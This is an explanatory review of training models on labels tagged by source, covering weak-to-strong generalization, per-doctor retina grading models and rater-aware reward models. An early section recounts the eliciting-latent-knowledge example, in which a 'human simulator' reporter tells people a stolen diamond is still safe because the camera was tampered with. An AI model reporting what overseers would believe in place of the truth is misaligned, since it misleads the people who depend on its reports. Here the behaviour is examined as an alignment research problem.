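# Training AI models on labels tagged by source, and choosing the source at test time

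## How source tags work and what choosing one at test time means

Most machine-learning systems that grade images, answer questions or rate text learn from labels, which are answers people have written down for example inputs. Training adjusts the system until its own answers match the labels. The labels usually come from many sources. A hospital may have a dozen doctors grade the same kind of scan, and a chatbot company may pay thousands of people to say which of two replies they prefer. These labelers differ in skill and habit, and all make mistakes.

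A source tag is an extra input that identifies which labeler, or which kind of labeler, produced each label. Common practice is to discard this information and pool the labels, often by majority vote. With the tags, the model being trained (the student) learns how each labeler answers. After training, whoever runs the student picks the tag, and can ask for the answer a particular doctor would give, or a specialist, or (more ambitiously) someone who is never wrong. Nobody who is never wrong supplied any labels, so the student might respond to that last tag with the truth, the best labeler's opinion, or something else.

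### Learning the truth or learning the labeler

A student trained on human answers could learn either of two different behaviors, which can look identical on the training data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named both. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" and learns from human answers about scenes simple enough for the humans to be sure.

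Suppose a complicated series of actions ends with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to show it in place. The predictor must represent the rigging internally to predict the picture. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents into human terms, called the direct translator, will answer that the diamond is gone. A reporter that predicts what a human would believe after watching the video, called the human simulator, will answer that the diamond is safe. In the simple training scenes the humans believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss.

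Mistakes in the labels break that tie in favor of the simulator, which is not the model we want. Where a human labeler erred, the simulator reproduces the error and the translator does not, so the simulator fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues observe that the simulator is in a sense the correct model of how the labels came about.

A source tag could help by letting the student attribute a wrong label to the labeler who gave it. Without the tag, the student can fit that label only by getting the question wrong. The plan is for the student to learn to simulate every labeler well, so its answers at test time depend on which labeler it is asked to simulate.

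### Weak-to-strong generalization

Students do not always copy their labelers, even with no tag. The experiment that set the terms for later work is now three years old. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's labels. The small model is the weak supervisor. In nearly every setting the large student came out more accurate than its supervisor, which is what the term weak-to-strong generalization means. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

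PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same model trained on true labels. A PGR of 1 means the student is as accurate as it would have been with true labels. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including the errors, gets a PGR of 0.

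On 22 language-classification datasets, Burns and colleagues often found PGRs above 50% for the largest students. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. For reward models, which learn to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, PGR was roughly 10%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when they added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels.

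A student can beat the labels it trains on partly because it doesn't fit them fully. With unlimited data, plain training should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large: accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. EleutherAI, an open research group, explains in Bayesian terms that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth, which enough labels will outweigh. Burns and colleagues also warned that their students may have had trouble imitating small models in particular, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, and so at copying human mistakes.

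Later work has confirmed the basic effect and marked out its limits. EleutherAI found it on all 21 datasets where there was room for it, with open models, though most of its attempts to improve on plain training failed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families and found that the effect appears only after enough pretraining. In their mathematical model the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that the supervisor's bias determines. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. Good scores at home often failed to carry over. One method reached a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset and still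 transferred negatively to another. (A figure like that also shows a weakness of the measure, which blows up when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling.)

The highest scores so far come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend a week tuning four known methods on a chat-preference dataset, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the team applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on coding. One of the agents' ideas bears directly on source tags because it estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. At production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, it gained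 half a point, which is within noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the large model's own preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct much.

### The student with and without a tag

Write x for the question, y for the label and s for the source tag. Training pushes the student's predicted probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. A student that never sees s therefore learns a blend:

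p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

The last factor is how labeler s answers question x. The weight p(s | x) is the chance that a label on x came from s. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula. If lawyers write most of the answers to legal questions, the blend on those questions is mostly lawyers' answers, so even the untagged student gets expert answers. The paper proves that an untagged student can beat both of two labelers only if, on average over the test questions, the labeler more likely to answer is also the better one.

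A student model given the source tag s learns each labeler's distribution p(y | x, s) separately. Choosing a tag at test time replaces the sum over labelers with one labeler's distribution, so it no longer matters how many labels that labeler gave, provided there were enough to learn from.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys several ways to build a model that uses source tags. The model can have a separate output layer for each labeler on top of shared layers. It can instead learn a vector for each labeler and combine it with its representation of the question, which works better when there are thousands of labelers who each gave only a few labels. A language model can take the tag as part of its prompt.

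An older approach, which goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each item has one hidden true label z and that each labeler has a table of error rates. It searches for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable, summing over the possible values of z. Because it infers z from which labelers agree, it works only as well as agreement indicates truth. A tagged student has no variable for the truth, so it can output the truth only through the choice of s.

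### A worked example

Suppose a set of 1,000 yes/no questions contains 600 easy questions that both novices and experts answer correctly, 300 hard questions that only experts answer correctly, and 100 trick questions that everyone gets wrong. On every question, novices give 80% of the labels and experts give 20%. Suppose also that the student learns these frequencies perfectly.

| Questions | Novices | Experts | Untagged student's probability for the right answer |
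|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | right | right | 100% |
| 300 hard | wrong | right | 20% |
| 100 trick | wrong | wrong | 0% |

If the untagged student always gives its most probable answer, it gets only the easy questions right and scores 60%, the same as a novice. If it draws its answers at random according to its probabilities, it also gets a fifth of the hard questions right and scores 66%. This second score is the average of the labelers' scores, weighted by how many labels they gave (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90).

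*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a student that samples from the blend cannot outperform its best labeler, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. The paper also shows that taking the most probable answer amounts to a majority vote, which can beat every labeler when the labelers' mistakes are scattered. Its untagged chess models, trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, played at around 1500 when they chose their most probable move. In a simulation by Abreu and colleagues, 100 labelers each knew only a fifth of the facts and erred independently, and the student's top answers were still more than 80% correct. The novices in the example all miss the same 300 questions, so voting makes the student's answers worse.

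With source tags, the student scores 60% when asked for a novice's answers and 90% when asked for an expert's, although experts gave only a fifth of the labels. If novices are the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 100%, the expert tag's PGR is (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.75. It falls to zero if experts are the weak supervisor, because a perfectly trained student given the expert tag answers as an expert would, even on the trick questions. Unlimited data drive PGR to zero for the same reason in the experiments with one supervisor. A score above 90% has to come from imperfect imitation or from a tag that isn't in the data.

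The hidden-truth method does badly here. If it starts from the majority answer, it estimates that novices are never wrong and that experts are wrong on 300 questions, and its later steps don't correct this. Xu and Jurgens mention outnumbered experts as a reason to distrust majority voting. The tagged student avoids the problem because the person who sets the tag judges who is right. That person needs some other source of evidence that the experts are the better labelers.

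### What a new tag value can mean

The tag values discussed so far all appeared in training. Asking for better labels than the best labeler gives requires a new value, and then the form of the tag matters.

An arbitrary tag is a bare identifier, such as "rater 17", that gets all its meaning from the labels it appeared with in training. If training covered raters 1 to 50, "rater 51" has no meaning, and the student's response to it depends on accidents of initialization or of how the digits look. An ordered tag is a value on a scale, such as a chess rating, so a new value has a definite relation to the old ones. A student that has seen how play changes from 1000 to 1300 to 1500 can at least tell which direction to extrapolate for 1700. A descriptive tag is a phrase, such as "a board-certified radiologist", made of words the student learned in pretraining. The student can use the meanings of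 those words to interpret a new phrase.

Only ordered and descriptive tags give meaning to a value that wasn't in the training data. The most direct test of whether the student uses that meaning had discouraging results. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings that 2,614 people gave to texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Some versions of the model were given only the text. Others were also given a numerical identifier for each rater, the rater's age, gender, race and education, or both.

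On new texts rated by people in the training data, the descriptions helped a little and the identifiers helped much more. Adding descriptions to identifiers did not help further. For people absent from training, the identifiers did not help, as expected, and the descriptions barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that in the first test the descriptions had mostly helped with people who had a unique combination of attributes, so the model had been using the descriptions to identify individuals.

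This is limited evidence, because age and education may be poor predictors of how a person rates an email for politeness, and a description of skill could be more informative about the labels that follow. But any student whose training data contain only a few descriptions can take the shortcut. The worked example has two, "novice" and "expert", and a student could fit every label while treating them as "source 1" and "source 2".

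At test time, someone could set the tag to "ideal", meaning a labeler who is always right. No training example carries that tag, so the training loss is the same however the student responds to it. A student that ignores the tag and falls back on the blend scores 60% with its top answers. One that treats "ideal" as a very good expert scores 90%, and one that treats it as the truth, and has learned the truth, scores 100%. An ordered tag offers no obvious way past 90% either, because novices and experts answer the trick questions identically, leaving no trend to extend. The choice between direct translator and human simulator, which arises with the labels, arises again with the tag. Christiano and colleagues thought it was not obvious which of the two training would find, even if the labels contained no mistakes. The reason for optimism about the "ideal" tag is that a pretrained student may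 have already learned the answers to some trick questions and may connect the word "ideal" with them.

The labels alone cannot distinguish trick questions from easy ones, because everyone agrees on both. Some clean labels, meaning labels known to be true, would help. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a family of linear students that unlabeled data cannot determine how much a weak supervisor is worth to the student, and that clean labels provide the missing information.

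### The coverage problem

No training examples have the "ideal" tag. An ordinary tag can also have no examples on some questions, and choosing it for those questions makes the model extrapolate, even if the tag is common elsewhere in the training data.

This is likely to be common, because experts are expensive and organizations save them for difficult cases. In a version of the worked example where novices label every question but experts label only the 300 hard ones and the 100 trick ones, the student sees plenty of easy questions and plenty of expert labels, but no expert labels on easy questions. With the expert tag, it could get all 600 easy questions right or all of them wrong and still fit every label perfectly, so its overall score with that tag could be anything from 30% to 90%.

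Experts contradicted the novices on 300 of the 400 questions they labeled, so a student could learn to reverse the novice answer under the expert tag, with exceptions for the trick questions. If it also did this on the easy questions, where the novices were right, it would land at the bad end of that range. A network that shares most of its computation across tags will probably do better. But the training loss would be the same in both cases, and so would the results on held-out expert labels, since those would also come only from hard and trick questions.

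The theory of untagged students mostly assumes this difficulty away. Zhang and colleagues have every labeler answer questions from the same distribution, in which every question has some chance of appearing. They acknowledge that their chess data cannot meet this assumption, because after about the fifteenth move a game has usually reached a position that no player in the dataset has faced. They rely on the network to represent similar positions similarly. Abreu and colleagues let labelers specialize. Their results on voting and specialization require only that each test question could have come up for some labeler, and they treat wholly new questions as a separate case in which the student must combine what different labelers know. Coverage by some labeler is a reasonable requirement for a student that answers from the blend, but a tagged student needs the question to be one that the chosen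 labeler could have received.

When a tag refers to real labelers, the gap is cheap to find and fairly cheap to fix, because developers can also send the experts a random sample of the easy questions. A few dozen of their answers, held back from training, would show whether the expert tag works on those questions. Adding a larger number to the training data would teach the student how experts answer them.

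## Modeling each doctor separately in medical image grading

Doctors often disagree about the same image, so medical imaging researchers had an early reason to track who supplied each label. In *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (2012), Yan, Rosales and colleagues assumed a hidden true label for every case, as Dawid and Skene had. They also let each labeler's accuracy vary with the case, so that a doctor could be reliable on sharp images and unreliable on noisy ones. Deep learning then made it practical to imitate each doctor separately. Researchers first combined these imitations, and later began choosing a single doctor to imitate for a different purpose.

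### One output per doctor

In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale from photographs of the back of the eye. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

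The training set held 126,522 photographs, graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, most of whom had seen only a small fraction of them. Each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs got a separate output in the network, and the other 24 shared a thirty-first. One large image network turns a photograph into features, and each of the 31 outputs turns those features into probabilities for the five grades. If doctors 4 and 17 graded a photograph, training on it adjusts only outputs 4 and 17 and the shared network. Reading output 17 serves the same purpose as setting an arbitrary tag to "doctor 17".

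For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test photographs. This excluded their most expert doctors, so the test grades come from people more skilled than anyone the network learned to imitate.

| Training and combination | Error on five grades |
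|---|---|
| One output, average opinion of the doctors | 23.83% |
| One output, labels cleaned with estimates of each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| 31 outputs, equal weights | 21.86% |
| 31 outputs, one learned weight per doctor | 20.58% |
| 31 outputs, learned weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% |

At test time the network computes all 31 modeled opinions and averages them. Nobody selects a doctor.

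The baseline in the first row uses every grade. With the usual training loss, fitting the average of a photograph's grades amounts to fitting the grades one at a time, so the baseline lacks only the information about which doctor gave each grade. The drop from 23.83% to 21.86% therefore comes from adding that information. Guan and colleagues do not report a network trained on majority votes. They explain the drop by saying that predicting each doctor's grade is a more demanding task than predicting the average, so the network learns more from each photograph. Reweighting may also contribute, since the baseline weights doctors roughly in proportion to how much they graded, while the 31-output network weights them equally. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

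### Learning how much each doctor counts

The best result needed a second phase of training. Guan and colleagues froze the doctor models and gave each one a weight wⱼ, with the weights summing to 1. The prediction for a photograph x is then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(y | x)

where pⱼ is the modeled opinion of doctor j. This has the same form as the untagged student's blend, but the weights no longer depend on who happened to label what.

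The researchers had no true labels for the training photographs, so they learned the weights from the doctors' grades. For each photograph, they set aside the models of the doctors who had graded it and adjusted the weights of the remaining models to bring their combined prediction closer to those doctors' grades. A doctor's model therefore gained weight if it helped predict other doctors' grades.

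The method still treats agreement as evidence of truth, so it can fail when doctors share mistakes. Suppose doctor A is right on 90% of yes/no cases, while B and C are right on 80% and always make the same mistakes, independently of A's. Suppose also that the network imitates all three perfectly. On cases that B graded, C's model matches B's grade every time, while A's model matches it only 74% of the time. The same happens on cases that C graded, where B's model always matches. Cases that A graded provide no evidence about A's weight, because the procedure excludes A's model on them. A's weight therefore shrinks toward zero and the combination scores 80%, although A alone would score 90%. If all three doctors erred independently, a simple majority vote would score about 93% and beat A.

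Measured against the specialists' consensus, which is an outside check, learned weights cut the error by a further 1.28 points, so agreement among these doctors was a reasonable guide to accuracy. But Guan and colleagues give no error rate for any single doctor's model, and the best of the 31 might have beaten the combination. The fact that the learned weights didn't settle on one doctor is poor evidence against this, because penalties during training pulled them toward equality and their target was other doctors' opinions.

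Later methods also model each labeler and then combine the results. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, considered datasets where each image has a single label and some labelers deliberately give their second-best guess. Their method trains a model of each labeler, uses it to predict how that person would have labeled the other images, and combines all the labels with a standard method. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *QuMAB*, model annotators who judge, for instance, how happy or safe a street looks. Each annotator is represented by a learned vector in a shared network. The consensus is a majority vote over the modeled annotators, though such questions may have no true answer for the vote to approximate.

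### The annotator's identity as an input

A simpler design has one output and takes the annotator's identity as input along with the example. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this with BERT, a leading language model of the time, by adding an annotator identifier before the text. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

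The annotators in these datasets wrote the examples, so the identifier indicated who wrote each one. Writers have habits that correlate with the answer, such as a tendency one might have to make the correct option the longest. The model could have used these habits, so the gains don't show that it learned which annotators to trust.

If a model predicts labels better when it is told their source, then p(y | x, s) differs from p(y | x), meaning that the source carries information about the label beyond what the model gets from the example. That information could be about the source's skill, but it could equally be about taste, as it might be with raters of chatbot answers, or about a quirk of how someone writes. Distinguishing these requires an outside standard, such as the retina specialists' consensus, because any of them could improve the model's predictions of the labels in the dataset.

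Geva and colleagues also found that BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA it identified the five most productive writers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, though on MNLI its scores stayed below 0.5. Leaving out the tag therefore doesn't guarantee that a student ignores the source. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from groups of five writers absent from training than with a random split. Harder questions probably don't fully explain the drop, because in a related test on the most productive writers, moving a small share of a writer's questions into the training set raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

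Separate outputs remain a standard choice for language tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares new methods for subjective tasks with older ones, including separate outputs.

### When keeping every label beats a vote

Whether to keep individual labels is partly a statistical question, which *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) answers for a simple case. Each example x gets yes/no labels from m labelers. There is one correct linear boundary, described by a vector θ, and a labeler says yes with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩). The quantity ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. The curve σ determines how quickly a labeler becomes reliable as examples get further from the boundary, and it can differ between labelers.

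If the student's model of σ is correct, keeping every label is better than taking a majority vote. In the standard case with m labelers per example, the variance of the estimated boundary falls like 1/m with all the labels but only like 1/√m with majority votes. With 25 labelers, that is 1/25 versus 1/5, ignoring constants. Only examples whose outcome is in doubt help to locate the boundary precisely, and voting leaves roughly 1/√m of those in doubt, because a vote among 25 people nearly always comes out the same way unless the example is very close to the boundary. Voting also makes the student overconfident, since it learns how sure a whole panel would be.

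Aggregation is safer when the student's model of σ is wrong, for instance because it ignores differences in skill between labelers. Adding labelers then eventually stops reducing the variance with all labels, while the variance with majority votes keeps falling like 1/√m. Cheng and colleagues recover the faster rate by first estimating each labeler's reliability and then fitting all the labels with those estimates. This requires knowing who gave each label and having reliability estimates that converge to the right values.

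Their experiments mostly match the theory. On 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, keeping all the labels gave lower error and better-calibrated probabilities than combining them by vote. On a set of 10,000 everyday images, where labelers were unanimous on more than 80%, they saw little difference until they restricted the test to 441 images that people found hard. Both tests measured error against the labelers' own answers. A third test used simulated labelers, so the true labels were known, and there keeping all the labels also beat Dawid and Skene's method.

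The theory assumes that every labeler is more likely to be right than wrong on every example, so a large enough panel is always right. The novices in the worked example don't meet this assumption on the hard questions, where more of their labels would only make a student more confident in the wrong answers, with or without voting.

### Using the names in training and dropping them afterwards

A recent method uses labelers' identities to learn how reliable they are, then answers without any of them. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tune a language model on the assumption that annotator i gives label y with probability

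βᵢ · p(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here p(y | x) is the model's own prediction, K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 learned for each annotator. An annotator with β = 0 guesses at random. At test time the model outputs p(y | x), which is the formula's prediction for an annotator with β = 1. This is like requesting an ideal labeler's answer, but only in the sense of a labeler who never guesses. The formula does not correct mistakes that the reliable annotators share.

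The method works well when annotators differ a lot. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia comments labeled as personal attacks or not, using the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. A 250-million-parameter model trained with the method reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 84.9% using majority votes, 91.6% using Dawid and Skene's method and 96.3% using true labels. The method made no real difference on Reddit comments labeled for emotion by trained raters of similar quality.

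In another simulation, with two-choice questions about everyday physics, each question was labeled by only one of three annotators. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, so most labels were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 780-million-parameter model gave 26.3% accuracy, but REALM gave 76.5%, close to the 77.8% from training on true labels. The labels alone can't explain this, because always choosing the wrong answer would match more of them than always choosing the right one. Most likely, the pretrained model already favored the right answers, so its answers matched the accurate annotator's more often from the start, and training quickly lowered β for the other two. If so, the result supports the hope that pretrained knowledge can identify the better labeler when a majority vote would pick the worse ones.

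### Choosing one expert at test time

Work from 2025 and 2026 lets a user pick the expert, mainly in segmentation, which means outlining a tumor or organ on a scan. *DiffOSeg* (2025) describes a single model that draws either a consensus outline or a particular expert's, depending on a learned prompt. In *ProSona* (2025), the user describes the annotation style in words. On lung nodule and prostate scans, it beat D-Persona, an earlier personalized method, by more than one point in mean Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) lists further variants, including one that uses arbitrary tags.

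These methods aim to imitate individual experts, not to find the most accurate one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025), for example, defines the goal of personalization as mimicking the corresponding annotator. A high mimicry score doesn't show whether the chosen expert is more accurate than the combination. Jury learning, which Ghiasvand and colleagues mention as related work, falls between choosing one expert and combining them all, because the user chooses a mix of annotators to represent a desired social perspective.

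The closest thing to evidence that selection helps accuracy is a small, older study. In *Let's agree to disagree*, Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019) had six trained raters classify 2,202 small brain lesions, and built a network that predicts both each rater's label and the consensus. The predictions suggested that two of the raters were inconsistent. When asked, both said they had undergone clinical retraining, which may have shifted their labels. Retraining the network without them improved its predictions of the consensus, though the test covered only 184 lesions from two patients, and the consensus itself may be wrong. If clinical retraining was the cause, a tag such as "rater 3" covered two different ways of labeling, one from before the retraining and one from after. A network given that tag would predict a mixture of the two unless the tag also included the date.

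## Reward models that know which rater is speaking

When doctors grade a scan differently, they disagree about a fact, and a panel of specialists can often settle it. People who compare two chatbot replies may have no fact to disagree about. One rater picks the worse reply by mistake, while another picks it because they like short replies. However accurately a model predicts each rater separately, developers still have to decide whose preferences the chatbot should be trained to satisfy.

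### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give replies scores that predict the raters' choices. Developers then train the chatbot, called the policy, to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from many language models. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the South African president is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that political positions change. The rater preferred the second reply.

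Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts r to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

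This formula has no rater in it. If each rater i has a separate reward rᵢ, the pooled data show only the average

p̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′))

which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability. A single r has to fit it. Suppose one rater likes formal replies and another likes casual ones just as strongly. The average is 50%, so the reward model scores both styles the same and serves neither person, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, point out. With three replies the average can even run in a circle. If a third of raters rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No set of scores can reproduce that, and the best fit gives all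 three replies the same score although every rater has a clear favorite.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, put a number on the loss. If 51% of users prefer one reply and 49% the other, a policy that always gives the same reply disappoints 49% of them. A policy that knows the user can please everyone. In general, let z̄ be the probability that a given user prefers the first reply. Then

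E[max(z̄, 1 − z̄)] ≥ max(E[z̄], 1 − E[z̄])

The left side is the success rate of choosing a reply after learning who the user is, and the right side is the success rate of choosing before. They are equal if all users lean toward the same reply.

### Ways of putting the rater back

The smallest change gives each rater j a reliability factor βⱼ:

P(y beats y′ | x, j) = σ(βⱼ · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

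The factor plays the same role for comparisons as REALM's weight does for ordinary labels, so a rater with β = 0 guesses. Ranking research uses the idea too. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates rater quality inside a Bradley-Terry model, and describes a simpler version that an image-compression competition uses. As with REALM, the ideal rater is one who never guesses, which here means a very large β. This is true only because the formula assumes that all raters want the same thing and differ in how reliably they choose it. Liu and colleagues add that one number per person is too crude, since a rater can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others.

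A richer approach gives each rater u a vector of weights over K shared reward functions:

rᵤ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · φₖ(x, y)

One φ might reward brevity and another formality, although these functions emerge from training and don't come with names. Raters can now differ in their preferences, and no single value of w is correct.

A model with several reward functions still can't give separate predictions for different people unless its input identifies the rater. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for robots that mixes four expert modules, but the mixture depends on the robot's movements, not on who is judging them. If two people disagree about the same pair of movements, the model makes the same prediction for both, though it may cope better with noisy labels.

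### Rescaling each rater's scores

Some of the difference between raters lies in how they use the scale. In PRISM, people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, according to *PEARL* (2026), on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. The method predicts rater j's score for a reply as

score ≈ aⱼ · r + bⱼ

where r is the output of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on pooled PRISM preferences. The slope aⱼ describes how far the rater spreads scores out, and the offset bⱼ describes how generous the rater is.

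Most people gave too few ratings for a reliable estimate of two numbers, so the method pulls each estimate toward the population average, a technique called shrinkage. The rater's own estimate gets weight ω = τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the noise in this rater's estimate. The average gets the remaining weight. As someone gives more ratings, V falls and ω approaches 1.

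Raj tested this on held-out ratings from 1,394 people:

| Rescaling of the reward model's output | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| The same for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The last row is an 8.58% improvement over the shared rescaling. On a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the improvement was 5.88%, compared with 8.13% for a rival method that groups raters around learned prototypes. Shrinkage beats the shared rescaling once a person has given five ratings, while separate rescaling without shrinkage needs about twenty. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Because it affects estimates most for people with few ratings, Raj recommends checking how it affects minorities whose views are truly unusual.

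These gains have almost no effect on which reply the model prefers. Rescaling a rater's scores with a positive slope cannot change their order, and the model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly with either the shared or the personal version. Asking for rater 17's scores instead of rater 40's changes the numbers but not the favorite. Most of the improvement came from the offset, which achieved 7.46% alone, and the offset has no effect on policy training because it raises every reply's score equally. The slope does affect training because it sets how strong the reward is relative to the penalty for drifting. If developers average several raters' rewards, raters with steep slopes also count for more.

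Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency could stand in for the rater's identity. Only gender had a reliable effect, on the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Orlikowski and colleagues found much the same when they gave a model descriptions of raters instead of identifiers.

### Inferring a new rater from a few choices

If a rater is not in the training data, a few examples of their choices can replace the identifier, because the model infers from them what kind of rater this is.

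Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer examples of a person's choices as input and have it predict that person's next choice, with no retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer mispredicts some new raters however many choices it sees. The model multiplies each example choice by the difference in features between the two options, then averages the results. As a person's preference gets stronger, their choices follow it almost every time and the average stops growing. The model predicts from this average using a fixed linear rule fitted to the training raters, so it misjudges people whose preferences are stronger or weaker than theirs.

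The theorem is about one architecture, so the paper overstates it by calling this a fundamental limit of yes/no choices. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the new rater's weights from the same choices, given enough of them.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice took. In a standard psychological model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. If z is the choice (+1 or −1) and t is the time it took, the difference in reward between the two options equals ½ · E[z] / E[t]. This ratio keeps growing with the strength of the preference, so a linear rule can fit it.

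| Data and model | Times recorded? | Familiar kind of rater | New kind of rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one-layer model | no | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simulated, one-layer model | yes | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | no | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | yes | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | no | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | yes | 71.0% | 70.5% |

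The food data come from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. In the simulations, response times helped a great deal with new kinds of rater but somewhat reduced accuracy on familiar ones. It is unclear whether they would help with chatbot replies, because raters spend much of the time reading, and a long reply takes longer to read whatever the rater thinks of it. Sun and colleagues also say that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

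Lee and colleagues compared their method directly with a pooled model on chatbot replies. The method estimates the weights w from a few of a person's choices, along with how uncertain those weights are. Someone with three recorded choices, or with inconsistent ones, gets a broad estimate, and training counts predictions that depend on it less heavily. With a 600-million-parameter model, the method predicted 61.8% of PRISM choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for the pooled model. It scored 62.9% against 60.9% on summaries of Reddit posts, and 95.3% against 90.4% on simulated raters with very diverse tastes.

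The other four personalized methods in the comparison did worse. All of them scored below the pooled model on the simulated raters, and on PRISM one scored 59.2% and another 60.0%. So knowing the rater helps in principle, but estimating a rater's taste from a few choices adds enough noise to cancel the benefit unless the method is careful. PRISM participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average. Using a bigger model helps more than personalizing. Raj's pooled 7-billion-parameter model ranked about three percentage points more pairs correctly than a matched model with half a billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues gained 1.7 points by personalizing.

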